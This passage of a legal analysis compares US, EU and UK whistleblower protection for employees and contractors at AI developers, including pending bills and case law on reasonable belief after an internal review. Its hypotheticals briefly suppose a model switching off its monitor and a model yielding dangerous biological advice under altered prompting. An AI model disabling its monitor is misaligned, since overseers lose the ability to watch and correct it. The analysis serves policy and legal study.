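The main federal proposal is the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which Republican senator Chuck Grassley of Iowa introduced in the US Senate with senators from both parties. It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors of almost any business, regardless of revenue or computing power. It defines AI very broadly but excludes common products with AI embedded in them, such as word processors.

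The bill protects reports on two subjects. One is an "AI security vulnerability", a security failure that could let someone acquire state-of-the-art AI technology by theft or other means. Leopold Aschenbrenner's warning that foreign governments could steal OpenAI's secrets would fit this definition. An employee who reports one doesn't have to estimate casualties or criticise the company's response.

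The other subject is an "AI violation", which can mean either of two things:

- a breach of federal law connected with developing, deploying or using AI
- a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security

Under the bill, employees could report to a supervisor, a colleague who they reasonably believe has authority to act, a regulatory or law enforcement agency, the Attorney General, or any member or committee of Congress. Including Congress would settle the doubt under SB 53 about whether it counts as a recipient. The bill does not cover reports to the press or outside researchers, so it would not have protected what Balesni sent to Greenblatt.

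Evaluators would have less protection than contractors. Gitau and colleagues point out that a researcher at an organisation like METR is usually employed by that organisation and has no contract of their own with the developer. If the developer demands the researcher's removal from a project, the researcher may have no claim against the developer. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to cover anyone a developer has given access to a non-public system under a written agreement.

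An employee who wins would get their job back with the same seniority, twice the back pay they are owed, with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. Under the bill, contracts could not waive these rights, and employers could not force a dispute into arbitration first. A confidentiality agreement could not remove a report's protection, but the company could still ask staff to sign a misleadingly broad one. Gitau and colleagues therefore propose a rule like the SEC's that would forbid agreements that discourage reporting.

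Before suing under the bill, an employee must complain to the Secretary of Labor and wait 180 days for a decision. The complaint follows the procedure in the aviation whistleblower statute, which gives employees only 90 days to file. Legal 500 highlights a six-year period for bringing a claim, but in the bill's text that period applies to lawsuits. An employee who relied on it and waited to complain could therefore lose the right to sue.

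### Does a clearance count as an appropriate response?

The federal Whistleblower Protection Act, which covers government employees, protects a report of a substantial and specific danger regardless of how the employer has responded to it. The AI bill protects such a report only if the employee reasonably believes that someone failed to respond appropriately to the danger. According to Gitau and colleagues, no federal whistleblower law has used this wording before. They warn that an employer could point to any response, however superficial, and argue that the employee had nothing to report. They want Congress to delete the phrase.

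They also say employees would have to establish both that there was a danger and that the response was inadequate. That seems too strong, because the bill protects information about conduct that the person "reasonably believes" is an AI violation, so an employee could be wrong about either point and still be protected. But the employee would need reasonable grounds for both beliefs, and a favourable internal review is evidence against both.

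The bill doesn't define an appropriate response. A developer would say that a careful review is one, because specialists examined the danger, wrote down their reasons and gave the decision to someone with authority. The employee could reply that examining a danger is different from reducing it. Both readings are plausible. The better reading is probably that a review can be an appropriate response but isn't automatically one, because otherwise the word "appropriately" would add nothing.

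On that reading, an employee with new evidence has the strongest case. If logs found after approval show that a model switches off its monitor, the earlier review can't have been a response to them. The company must respond to the logs, even if only by reopening the assessment and explaining why the clearance stands. An employee who shows that managers skipped a promised test also has a good argument, because an incomplete review is weaker evidence that the company responded adequately.

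If the reviewers considered the employee's evidence and concluded there was no serious danger, the employee has to explain why that conclusion was unreasonable or badly supported. Repeating the original test result would probably not be enough.

The security engineer who thinks one successful attack in a thousand is too many might do better under this bill than under most existing law. The engineer can argue that accepting that rate was not an appropriate response to the danger, without having to identify a broken rule or a false statement. But the bill sets no standard for how much risk is too much. The company would cite the chief executive's authority to accept the remaining risk, and a court might be reluctant to replace the company's judgement with its own.

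The clause also creates a problem before any review takes place. If an employee reports a danger to a federal agency the same day they discover it, the company arguably hasn't failed to respond, because it hasn't had time to. The same problem could arise with the employee's first warning to a manager. After a review, the employer could argue that it has already responded.

The wording has a reasonable purpose. Developers regularly discover dangerous capabilities and often fix them, and a report about a danger the company is already addressing may waste an agency's time. But an unnecessary report to a manager or regulator does little harm, because neither is likely to publish it. Dismissing someone for a correct early warning could discourage others from reporting. The simplest solution would be to delete the phrase. A smaller change would be to state that a completed review does not by itself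 prove that the company responded appropriately.

### What the FRONTIER Act would add and take away

In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft bill that tried to settle most of federal AI policy. The draft, the US House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), had a section on retaliation against AI whistleblowers. It also would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies develop AI models, a kind of override called preemption, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

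The authors then split the draft into separate bills so that each could go to the committee responsible for its subject (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The frontier safety rules became the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, in July. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office (2026) lists no whistleblower section. Obernolte also sponsors the House version of Grassley's bill, which may be one reason the FRONTIER Act leaves out retaliation.

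Even without such a section, the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would help some employees by imposing federal duties on developers. A developer would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and loss of control of a model would count even if nobody was hurt. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. If managers decided not to report an incident like the Hugging Face attack, an employee could report that decision as a violation of federal law. California's general whistleblower statute would protect the employee's report, since it also covers breaches of federal law.

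The FRONTIER Act and Grassley's bill would therefore work better together. Few federal rules specifically address AI safety, so the part of Grassley's bill about breaches of federal law has little to apply to. The FRONTIER Act would add such rules, and Grassley's bill would protect people who report that a developer broke them.

The Act would also require a licensed outside organisation to judge whether the largest developers have reduced catastrophic risk enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh the remaining risk. If new information undermined a favourable finding, the organisation would have seven days to tell the Commerce Department. It could also ask to speak to the developer's staff, so an employee with new logs might be able to show them to a second reviewer. But the official summary includes no provision that would stop the company from punishing the employee for doing so.

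Employees could also use a confidential mechanism for the public to report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department. Officials would have to review reports from developers but could choose whether to review those from the public, so an employee's warning might go unread even if officials reviewed the company's report of the same incident.

The override of state law is more worrying for whistleblowers. Trahan's office says the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting, and names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as targets. Retaliation isn't on that list, and generally applicable laws would survive, so SB 53's ban on punishing covered employees might survive too. But much of the conduct that California employees can now report as a violation could become legal. SB 53 forbids materially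 misleading statements about catastrophic risk wherever a developer makes them, while the FRONTIER Act's bans on false statements apply to specific documents, such as the report that accompanies a model and certain filings with the Commerce Department. A press release that wrongly described a safety test as complete might violate only the California rule.

A November redraft would reduce this risk. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the bill to override only less strict state laws. The new version would also require more incident reporting, along with disclosures and audits when developers use AI to build new models. None of the reported changes concerns retaliation. Obernolte had not agreed to the rewrite, and Trahan might go ahead without him.

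### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic has shared its own draft bill with members of Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that the draft would require the largest developers to test their models, publish safety plans, report major incidents and protect whistleblowers. The framework behind the draft applies to companies that develop very large models and have either annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion. Like the FRONTIER Act, it would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

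The law firm says the draft borrows language from California's recent AI laws. If that includes SB 53's definition of a covered employee, the protection could exclude contractors and most engineers who don't work on safety. A company that proposes rules for its own industry may prefer one national standard to several strict state ones. The proposal could still be sincere, but employees would need to read its definitions to judge whether it improves on the protection they already have.

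| Proposal | Protection from retaliation | Effect on state law |
|---|---|---|
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Employees and contractors at almost any business | No clause overriding it |
| June 2026 discussion draft | Yes, in a separate section | Three-year freeze on rules about AI development |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | None in the official summary | Overrides rules on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports |
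| FRONTIER Act, November redraft | None among the reported changes | Overrides only less strict laws |
| Anthropic's draft | Yes, at the largest developers | Overrides some rules on disclosure, evaluation and incident reports |

### Should Congress protect AI whistleblowers?

The best argument for a federal law is that protection now depends too much on where people work and what their job is. A contractor who tests models in California may know more about a danger than any employee, yet fall outside SB 53. Grassley's bill would protect such contractors in every state. It would also cover reports of a danger that might kill ten people, far below California's threshold.

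Supporters add that insiders often tell the public about new technology before regulators understand it. In a letter quoted in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 22 groups wrote that past disclosures often concerned conduct that was "dangerous but not yet illegal". Most of the signatories are advocacy organisations, and several support whistleblowers directly. Their point is hard to dispute for AI, because a developer can lawfully clear a model that its own staff consider unsafe.

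In California, business groups argued against new protections, saying that existing law was enough and that researchers often disagree about risk. The first argument is weak in most states, because existing law usually requires a violation of law. The second is better, because a federal judge would have trouble deciding whether a disputed biology test showed a substantial and specific danger, and companies might keep poor performers for fear of a lawsuit. But the legal test is whether the employee's belief was reasonable, so the judge wouldn't have to decide which side was right about the model.

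The breadth of Grassley's bill is a more serious problem. A hospital that uses AI to read scans or a bank that uses it to assess loans could face claims under the same law as OpenAI. That may be justified, since those systems can hurt people too, but it would send the Department of Labor many disputes unrelated to frontier models. The department also has a discouraging record with new whistleblower laws. Gitau and colleagues write that narrow readings of Sarbanes-Oxley led it to dismiss more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the employee worked for a subsidiary.

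Grassley's bill could also expose trade secrets, because it lets employees take information to any member of Congress, and a leak from one office could help a competitor or a foreign government. However, the bill protects only "lawful" acts, which gives employers some protection against people who steal files or reveal classified material. Employees would still need legal advice before sharing documents. The Defend Trade Secrets Act protects people who confidentially report a suspected violation of law, but Grassley's bill calls a poor response to danger an "AI violation" without making it illegal, so the Act may not cover employees who disclose trade secrets to report one.

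It also matters whether Congress passes the protection alone or in a package that overrides state law. The nonprofit Public Knowledge signed the letter supporting Grassley's bill, but it was also among the groups that criticised the June draft's override of state law, according to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026). These positions are consistent because the stand-alone bill would add to employees' existing protections, while a package could give them a federal right to report violations but remove some of the state duties whose violation they could report.

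Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the Senate on 15 May 2025, and it went to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions, according to the US Senate's official record of the bill (2025). The House version went to the Committee on Education and Workforce, according to congress.wiki's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025). In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass the Senate bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. Legal 500 reported on 5 November that the bill was still pending.

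Bills that have not passed expire when this Congress ends in early January 2027. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, and many of their candidates had promised to act on technology, but a sponsor would still have to reintroduce Grassley's bill. That would be a good time to change its wording about appropriate responses, before employees and courts have to interpret it.

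## What do the European Union and the United Kingdom offer AI employees?

Several American developers have staff in London, Dublin and Zurich, whose rights differ from those of colleagues in San Francisco. The EU protects almost anyone who learns of wrongdoing through work, but only if they report a breach of EU law. The UK protects a narrower group, but it covers reports of danger even when nobody has broken the law. Switzerland belongs to neither system and offers much less protection.

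### How the EU Directive works

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), usually called the Whistleblower Directive, sets minimum standards that each member state must write into its own law. It covers employees, self-employed contractors, shareholders, board members, trainees and people who work for a company's suppliers, and it can also cover former staff and job applicants. A contractor hired for a few weeks to test a model by attacking it would therefore have protection in the EU. In California, the same contractor would have to persuade a court that they were an employee.

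Companies with at least 50 workers must run an internal reporting channel. They have seven days to acknowledge a report and must give it to an impartial person or department. Within three months of the acknowledgement, they must tell the employee what they have done or plan to do, and why. The main part of OpenAI's policy sets no deadline for safety concerns, so the three-month limit could help its staff in the EU if their concern amounts to a breach of EU law.

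Employees can go straight to a national authority without using the internal channel first. The authority must also respond within three months, or six in justified cases. Member states may let an authority close a repetitive report if it adds nothing meaningful to one the authority has already dealt with, so someone who keeps objecting may need new evidence to have a second report considered. But this rule covers only matters the authority itself has already dealt with, so the authority can't use it to reject a first report just because the company has cleared the model.

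The EU's ban on retaliation covers poor performance assessments, withheld promotions, ostracism and blacklisting as well as dismissal. OpenAI excludes "performance management" from its definition of retaliation, but in the EU, giving an action that label would not by itself prevent it from counting as retaliation.

Under the Directive, a protected report doesn't violate a confidentiality agreement, even if it contains trade secrets, as long as the employee has reasonable grounds to believe the information is necessary to reveal the breach. Sending only the test results that show the problem is therefore safer than sending a whole folder of documents. Employees can't sign these rights away. The Directive sets stricter conditions for going public.

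### From what date does the Directive cover the AI Act?

Since 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, has applied the Directive to reports of breaches of the Act. Pingen's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (2026) explains that before then, employees were protected only if their concern also fell into an area the Directive already covered, such as product safety or privacy. AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) argues instead that the AI Act is itself a product safety law, so the Directive covered it from the start. Anyone who suffered retaliation for a report made before 2 August 2026 might still need that argument.

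The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's AI Act, came into force on 27 July, days before Article 87 took effect, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, shows no change to Article 87's protection for whistleblowers or its starting date. However, the package postponed the main requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as those that sort job applications, to December 2027 or August 2028, so employees who work on these systems have fewer breaches to report until then. The duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, although models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply.

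National law could still cause problems. A directive generally binds governments, not private employers, so an employee who sues a company normally has to rely on the national law that implements it. In a guide published by the Future of Life Institute before Article 87 took effect, Koivula and Koch warned that some countries might be slow to add the AI Act to their whistleblower laws. They also noted that in 2024 the European Commission had found shortcomings in several countries' rules, including their rules on retaliation.

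### When is a faulty assessment a breach of EU law?

The Directive's main limit is that it protects only reports of breaches, so a warning that a lawful release could kill thousands of people would not qualify. Breaches include conduct that defeats the purpose of an EU rule without violating its wording, and employees can also report breaches that are very likely to happen. As in California, the employee needs reasonable grounds, not proof.

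However, the AI Act gives an objector more to work with than SB 53 does. It presumes that a general-purpose model has the capabilities that create "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Osborne Clarke's copy of Article 55 shows that the provider of such a model must:

- evaluate it with standardised methods that reflect the state of the art, and document attempts to make it misbehave
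- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, including those from developing or using the model
- keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity

A developer that follows a careless framework and is honest about it could comply with SB 53 but still breach Article 55. Suppose a researcher gets dangerous biological advice from a model just by prompting it differently than the reviewers did. In Europe, the researcher can report this factual disagreement as a breach by arguing that the company's test fell below the state of the art.

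An employee who finds logs of a model switching off its monitor also has a reasonable case if the company refuses to look at them, because the company may be failing to assess and mitigate a systemic risk. If nobody was hurt and nothing was damaged, the event probably isn't a "serious incident", because the Act defines serious incidents by their consequences.

The security engineer who objects to letting one attack in a thousand through has a weaker claim. Providers must mitigate systemic risks, but the Act sets no maximum level of risk. The engineer could argue that accepting this rate defeats the Act's aim of a high level of protection for health and safety. The company would reply that the law lets it judge how much risk is acceptable. It could also cite the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which providers may use to show compliance and which lets them set their own criteria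 for acceptable risk.

Timing is another difficulty, because the Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, except testing in real-world conditions. Koivula and Koch think it is unclear whether an employee can report a risk that comes only from using a model inside the company. Article 55 mentions risks from development, which helps, but an employee who objects to further training of an unreleased model can't rely on that. It may be safer to report that the planned release is very likely to breach the Act. That argument may also fail if the company doesn't plan to offer the model in the EU.

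### The AI Office's reporting tool

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models, has had a whistleblower tool since November 2025. People with a professional connection to a model's provider can use it, including contractors and shareholders. According to the Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* page, they can anonymously submit reports in any EU language, attach documents and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. A separate complaints tool is open to the wider public, but complainants must identify themselves, according to the Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool* page.

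According to Pingen, the AI Office confirms receipt of a report within seven working days, says within 14 whether it is the right body to handle the case, and gives feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases. AIWI adds that three designated staff members receive the reports and need the whistleblower's consent to pass identifying information to anyone else. AIWI advised the Commission on the tool, so its praise for the tool isn't fully independent, and it acknowledges that it can't check how these promises work in practice.

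The tool invites reports of breaches of the AI Act and of "any other activities that could endanger fundamental rights, health, or public trust", but the law may not protect reports of the second kind. An employee who reports a grave but lawful danger could therefore have only the AI Office's confidentiality to rely on. Employees would be wise to name the article of the Act that the company may have breached.

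A report to the AI Office can have more effect than one to California's Attorney General, who has no clear mandate to act on a danger when no law has been broken. The AI Office can demand documents from a model's provider, evaluate the model, and ask the provider to restrict or withdraw it. If that evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, the Commission can ask the provider to reduce that risk without first finding a breach. The Commission began enforcing these rules only in August 2026, so it is too early to say how willingly it will use these powers.

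Koivula and Koch expected that employees would be best protected if they reported to national authorities, which could pass cases on to the Commission. The Directive gives employees the same protection if they report to EU bodies, so the choice between them may matter only where national law is incomplete.

### What UK law covers

The UK's Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 added whistleblower protection to the Employment Rights Act 1996. Workers can report information that they reasonably believe tends to show any of the following:

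- a criminal offence
- a failure to comply with a legal obligation
- a miscarriage of justice
- danger to any individual's health or safety
- damage to the environment
- sexual harassment, added in April 2026
- deliberate concealment of any of these

UK workers must also reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest. The law can protect a warning about danger even if it identifies no breach of law and gives no estimate of casualties, and the worker's job doesn't have to involve safety. The engineer who objects to one successful attack in a thousand therefore has a much better starting position in London than in Dublin under the Directive alone, or in San Francisco if the likely harm falls below California's threshold.

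The danger must already exist or be "likely", which may be hard to show for a low-probability catastrophe. In *Kraus v Penna* (2004), a case about legal obligations, the Employment Appeal Tribunal read "likely" as more probable than not. An employer could argue that a 2% chance of disaster falls far short of that. The employee can answer that the Act requires likely danger, not likely harm, and that a 2% chance of mass death is a danger. That seems the more natural reading, but no court appears to have applied it to an AI model.

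British law can protect a report about a problem anywhere in the world, including a breach of another country's law. It can therefore protect an employee in London who tells managers that the company has breached SB 53 or the EU's AI Act.

The Act covers employees, agency staff and many contractors who do the work personally. It generally leaves out volunteers, job applicants and people who are genuinely in business for themselves. The Act also protects a warning from an evaluator at an outside testing organisation to the developer, because it covers reports to whoever is responsible for the problem. But, as under Grassley's bill, the evaluator may have no claim against a developer that retaliates.

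### Which UK body could receive a warning about a model?

Outside the company, workers can most easily report to a "prescribed person", a body the government has listed for particular subjects. They must reasonably believe that the matter falls within that body's remit and that what they say is substantially true. This test is stricter than the one for reporting to their employer.

No listed body specifically covers frontier AI. The Health and Safety Executive can receive reports about risks to the public from people's work, which might include the release of a dangerous model. However, local councils usually enforce health and safety law in offices, so a researcher worried about engineered pathogens might need to report to a council instead. The Information Commissioner can receive concerns about personal data. Members of Parliament are also on the list, but only for subjects that another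 listed body covers.

The AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models, would understand such a warning best, but neither it nor the EU's AI Office appears to be a prescribed person. A worker who writes to either would have to meet the tougher conditions for other outside disclosures. The Act treats a report made under a procedure the employer has authorised as a report to the employer, so a developer could protect warnings to the Institute by naming it in the company's whistleblowing policy. The government could protect them at every company by adding the Institute to the list of prescribed persons.

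The April 2026 reform on sexual harassment did not address AI. Some MPs and peers have proposed an independent Office of the Whistleblower, which could advise workers and enforce standards, but none of their bills appears to have become law.

### Dublin, London and Zurich compared

| Office | Danger that breaks no law | Breach of the AI Act | Main outside recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dublin | Protected under Irish law | Protected | Irish authorities, AI Office |
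| London | Protected | Protected if reported to the employer; harder if reported to the AI Office | Prescribed persons |
| Zurich | No specific statute | Can use the AI Office's tool, usually without EU protection | Swiss authorities, normally after the employer |

Ireland offers the widest protection of the three. Its Protected Disclosures Act 2014 covers reports of danger to anyone's health or safety, as British law does, and Ireland has since amended it to meet the Directive's standards. When Koivula and Koch wrote their guide, Ireland had not yet designated a body to receive reports about AI, but employees could report to the Protected Disclosures Commissioner.

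American companies can't easily avoid these rules through their contracts. According to Koivula and Koch, someone who works in the EU under a non-EU contract still has protection when reporting breaches of EU law. Under British law, it also doesn't matter which country's law governs the contract, but the employee needs a strong enough connection to Great Britain. Someone who normally works in San Francisco and spends a week in the London office would probably not have one.

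Swiss employees depend mainly on general employment law. In 2020 the Swiss parliament rejected a bill that would have set out when private-sector workers may report wrongdoing. Courts generally expect employees to approach the employer first, then an authority, and the public only as a last resort. Researchers in Zurich or California can report anonymously to the AI Office, but AIWI warns that the Directive doesn't protect people outside the EU from retaliation. Koivula and Koch think it does protect those who work abroad under an EU employment contract.

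## Is a belief in danger still reasonable after a review has rejected it?

The laws of California, New York, the EU and the UK differ on which dangers employees may report and to whom, but all require reasonable grounds for the report. A company can argue that its internal review left the employee with no such grounds. No court appears to have ruled on this argument in a case about an AI model, but courts and agencies have dealt with similar arguments from employers in nuclear power, aviation, retail and government. Their rulings suggest that a review weakens an employee's grounds only to the extent that it answers the employee's evidence.

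### What makes a belief reasonable?

Lawyers divide the reasonable-belief test into a subjective part, whether the employee actually holds the belief, and an objective part, whether someone with the same facts, training and experience could hold it. In *Michael Gale v. U.S. Department of Labor* (2010), a federal appeals court noted that every other appeals court to consider the question had read Sarbanes-Oxley this way, including the Ninth Circuit, which covers California.

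The subjective part requires that the employee honestly believed there was a danger. If an evaluator signs a review's conclusions and tells a colleague that the model is harmless, she will struggle to persuade a court that she thought it could kill thousands of people. Her emails and notes from the time would probably matter more than what she says after losing her job.

For the objective part, a court asks whether a reasonable person could reach the employee's conclusion, even if most experts would not. Two biologists can look at the same test results and reasonably disagree about whether a model would help someone make a pathogen. So even if a company shows that its reviewers were reasonable, the employee's belief may have been reasonable too.

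Employees can also be wrong and keep their protection. According to the First Circuit's decision in *Day v. Staples, Inc.* (2009), employees don't have to show under Sarbanes-Oxley that anyone broke the law. The U.S. Department of Labor's *USDOL/OALJ Nuclear and Environmental Whistleblower Digest* summarises a similar 2002 ruling that nuclear weapons workers did not have to prove an accident would otherwise have happened, because requiring such proof would have undermined the law's aim of preventing accidents.

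An employee's training can help or hurt her claim that her belief was reasonable. A biosecurity specialist may recognise a danger in a model's answer that a layperson would miss, but a court will also expect her to notice an obvious flaw in her own test. In *Allen v. Administrative Review Board* (2008), the Fifth Circuit judged a certified accountant's belief about accounting rules from the perspective of an accounting expert. A court might more readily excuse the same flaw in a test by an engineer with no background in biology, but it would also ask why he was so confident about a subject he didn't know.

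### When does a review end the right to refuse work?

The clearest rule about reviews comes from a nuclear industry case, *Pensyl v. Catalytic* (1984). The Secretary of Labor held that workers may refuse work they honestly and reasonably believe is unsafe. The refusal loses its protection once responsible managers, and government inspectors if appropriate, have investigated the hazard, found the work safe and adequately explained this to the worker.

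The Administrative Review Board's decision in *Eltzroth v. Amersham Medi-Physics, Inc.* (1999) shows how much can depend on the word "adequately". The Board decides whistleblower appeals for the Labor Department. Ted Eltzroth, who had a degree in engineering physics, took a job inspecting radioactive pellets in 1997. On his second day he put a radiation detector inside a protective glove, found that radiation was getting through, and refused to continue the work.

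Eltzroth's supervisor and Amersham's radiation safety officer spoke to him three times over two days. They explained the shielding and the legal limits, and said other inspectors' doses were far below those limits. The safety officer told him the detector was designed to find contamination, not to measure doses, and offered him documents, which he did not ask to see. According to the supervisor, Eltzroth said he would not do the job unless the company reduced his exposure to zero. The company then dismissed him.

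The Board agreed that Eltzroth's first refusal was reasonable and protected, even though state inspectors later found that doses at the plant were within the limits. But a majority held that Eltzroth lost that protection once the company had adequately explained why the work was safe, and would have lost it anyway by demanding zero exposure, which no regulation required.

One member, E. Cooper Brown, dissented because he thought Amersham had answered the wrong question. Eltzroth testified that he was worried about his unshielded forearms, but the badge measuring his hand dose was on a ring under the glove. Managers told him that inspectors handled 10 to 30 pellets at a time, while his trainer's notes described batches of 80. Brown also warned that under the majority's approach, a company could give vague answers until a frustrated employee made an unreasonable demand. The majority replied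 that there was no evidence in the record that Eltzroth had mentioned his forearms to his managers at the time.

Brown's dissent surveys earlier decisions, which give a better idea of what an employer has to do:

- In *Stockdill*, managers tested air samples and explained the results. The worker didn't ask to see the tests or say why he doubted them, and he lost.
- In *Blackburn*, the company described its usual safety procedures but not what it had done about the worker's particular concern. The refusal stayed protected.
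- In *Wilson*, the worker raised only general and often ambiguous concerns, so general answers were enough.
- In *Dobreuenaski*, the employer made extensive efforts in good faith to convince a worker who would not budge. It didn't have to succeed.

A belief in danger can also be reasonable when official rules permit what the employee objects to. In a 2011 case described in the U.S. Department of Labor's *USDOL/OALJ Reporter*, the complainant declined to fly an aircraft with a faulty door mechanism. Aviation rules allowed the airline to postpone the repair, and the airline tried to convince the complainant that the aircraft was safe. The Board agreed that these efforts did not make the safety concern unreasonable.

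### Does the same rule apply to speaking?

There are good reasons to think that *Pensyl* applies to refusals but not to warnings. If it applied to both, a developer could end an employee's protection by properly explaining its clearance.

The Board considered Eltzroth's complaints separately from his refusal to work. It said the law protected the complaints and that Amersham had not dismissed him for making them. It applied the rule about investigation and explanation only to his refusal.

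A refusal also disrupts an employer's work more than a warning does. If the only engineer who can deploy a model refuses, the release stops, whereas a warning leaves the decision with management or a regulator. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld a narrow right to refuse dangerous work in *Whirlpool v. Marshall* (1980). To use that right, employees must reasonably fear death or serious injury and reasonably believe that they have no less drastic alternative, but they can usually tell someone about the danger instead.

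SB 53 supports the same conclusion, because it protects disclosures made with reasonable cause and has no exception for dangers the company has already investigated. It doesn't expressly protect refusals. California's general whistleblower statute protects employees who refuse to take part in breaking the law, but it gives little protection to an engineer who refuses to deploy a model that the company may lawfully release.

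An employer's explanation can still weaken an employee's warning, as *Day v. Staples* shows. Kevin Day worked in the returns department at Staples, an office supplies company, for less than three months in 2005. He told managers that they were cancelling and reissuing collection orders to make their performance look better, and that this and other practices defrauded shareholders. The managers met with him repeatedly and explained their business reasons. The company's director of loss prevention investigated and found no fraud. When Day asked at his exit interview whether whistleblower law protected him, the director said it didn't, because his investigation had found nothing.

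The First Circuit ruled against Day because his claims didn't come close to the legal definition of fraud, not simply because the company had cleared itself. The figures he complained about never reached shareholders, and he was wrong about how his manager earned her bonus. The court added that an employer's explanations are relevant to whether a belief is reasonable, and that Day's belief, unreasonable from the start, became even less reasonable as he heard them. The lower court had gone further, saying that any reasonable concern he began with ended once managers explained themselves.

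These rulings are consistent if an explanation affects refusals and warnings differently. An adequate explanation ends the protection for refusing work. For a warning, it is one piece of evidence about whether the employee's belief was reasonable when they spoke. If an evaluator warns her manager on Monday and receives a convincing explanation on Thursday, Monday's warning should still be protected. If she repeats the warning on Friday, the explanation counts as evidence about whether her belief is still reasonable.

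In California, under the 2023 *Kolla's* ruling, telling people something they already know can still count as a disclosure. This largely answers another argument a company might make, that repeating a concern to people who have already reviewed it discloses nothing. But the employee's belief must still be reasonable, so an employee who repeats a discredited test result may lose even if repeating it counts as a disclosure.

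Another California case is closer to a dispute between experts. In *Ross v. County of Riverside* (2019), a prosecutor told his superiors several times that the county should drop a murder case because he believed the defendant was innocent. His superiors, who were experienced lawyers, heard his arguments, rejected them and continued the case. A Court of Appeal still let his whistleblower claim proceed.

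### How precise must the belief be?

The First Circuit required Day's theory to "at least approximate the basic elements" of securities fraud. Two years later, the Administrative Review Board was more lenient in *Sylvester v. Parexel International LLC* (2011). Two employees of a company that ran drug trials had reported that colleagues were falsifying clinical data. The Board held that they could reasonably believe the company was violating the law even if their report did not approximate each element of fraud.

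The law firm McGuireWoods wrote that the decision upset well-accepted standards, including a rule that complaints must relate "definitively and specifically" to a listed violation. But the Board kept the objective part of the test. It still asked what a reasonable person with the employee's training and experience could believe in the same circumstances, the National Law Review reports.

The difference could change the outcome of a case under SB 53. A court that followed the First Circuit might expect an evaluator to show how her evidence meets each part of the Act's definition of a catastrophic risk, while one that followed the Board might accept strong evidence that a safeguard against biological weapons had failed, even if she didn't estimate the casualties.

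Under *Sylvester*, employees also don't have to wait for a violation to happen or tell managers the basis for their belief, according to Whistleblowers Blog's *Sylvester wins at ARB in a victory for all whistleblowers*, which is written from the employees' side. After a review, though, keeping the basis private is a poor strategy, because an evaluator who never gave the reviewers her test results has weak grounds for complaining that they didn't address them.

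### Is it a danger or a disagreement?

Even if a company accepts that an employee's belief was reasonable, it may argue that the employee merely lost a policy argument. The leading case is *Lachance v. White* (1999). John White, a civilian education official in the US Air Force, criticised a programme that set standards for colleges teaching on military bases, and the Air Force reassigned him. White claimed that his criticism disclosed gross mismanagement and was therefore protected by the federal Whistleblower Protection Act.

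The Federal Circuit, which hears many appeals from government employees, asked whether a disinterested observer could reasonably conclude that there had been gross mismanagement, given the essential facts that the employee knew or could readily find out. It rejected a test based on what White and his colleagues sincerely thought. The court said the Act was not a weapon in arguments over policy.

In 2012 Congress added the disinterested observer test to the Act. It also excluded communications about lawful policy decisions from protection, unless the employee reasonably believes the communication reveals a violation of law, gross mismanagement or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The Act can therefore protect an employee who reports that a lawful, discretionary decision creates such a danger.

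The court in *Lachance* also presumed that officials do their jobs properly unless there is practically irrefutable proof that they didn't. Congress rejected that standard too, and under the amended Act substantial evidence is enough to overcome any such presumption. An AI company would have an even weaker case for the presumption, since its reviewers aren't public officials.

Employees who dispute how serious a problem is may not be protected. In *Sanders v. Energy Northwest* (2014), summarised in the Labor Department's digest, a worker at a nuclear power company argued with a supervisor about which department should fix one security violation and how severely to rate another violation. A federal court held that these arguments weren't protected because both sides agreed that the company would address the violations. The Ninth Circuit upheld the decision in 2016.

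An AI company could compare Sanders with an employee who wants a High capability rating raised to Critical. The comparison works if the dispute is only about the label, but it is much weaker if the rating determines whether the company must add safeguards before release, because then the two sides disagree about whether to address the danger at all.

California courts have adopted some of this reasoning. In *Mize-Kurzman v. Marin Community College District* (2012), a Court of Appeal held that the state's general whistleblower statute does not protect disclosures of debatable differences of opinion about policy, unless the employee reasonably believes that the policy breaks the law. The court in *Kolla's* later disapproved the part of that decision that denied protection for disclosing information that was already known, but it did not reject the part about policy.

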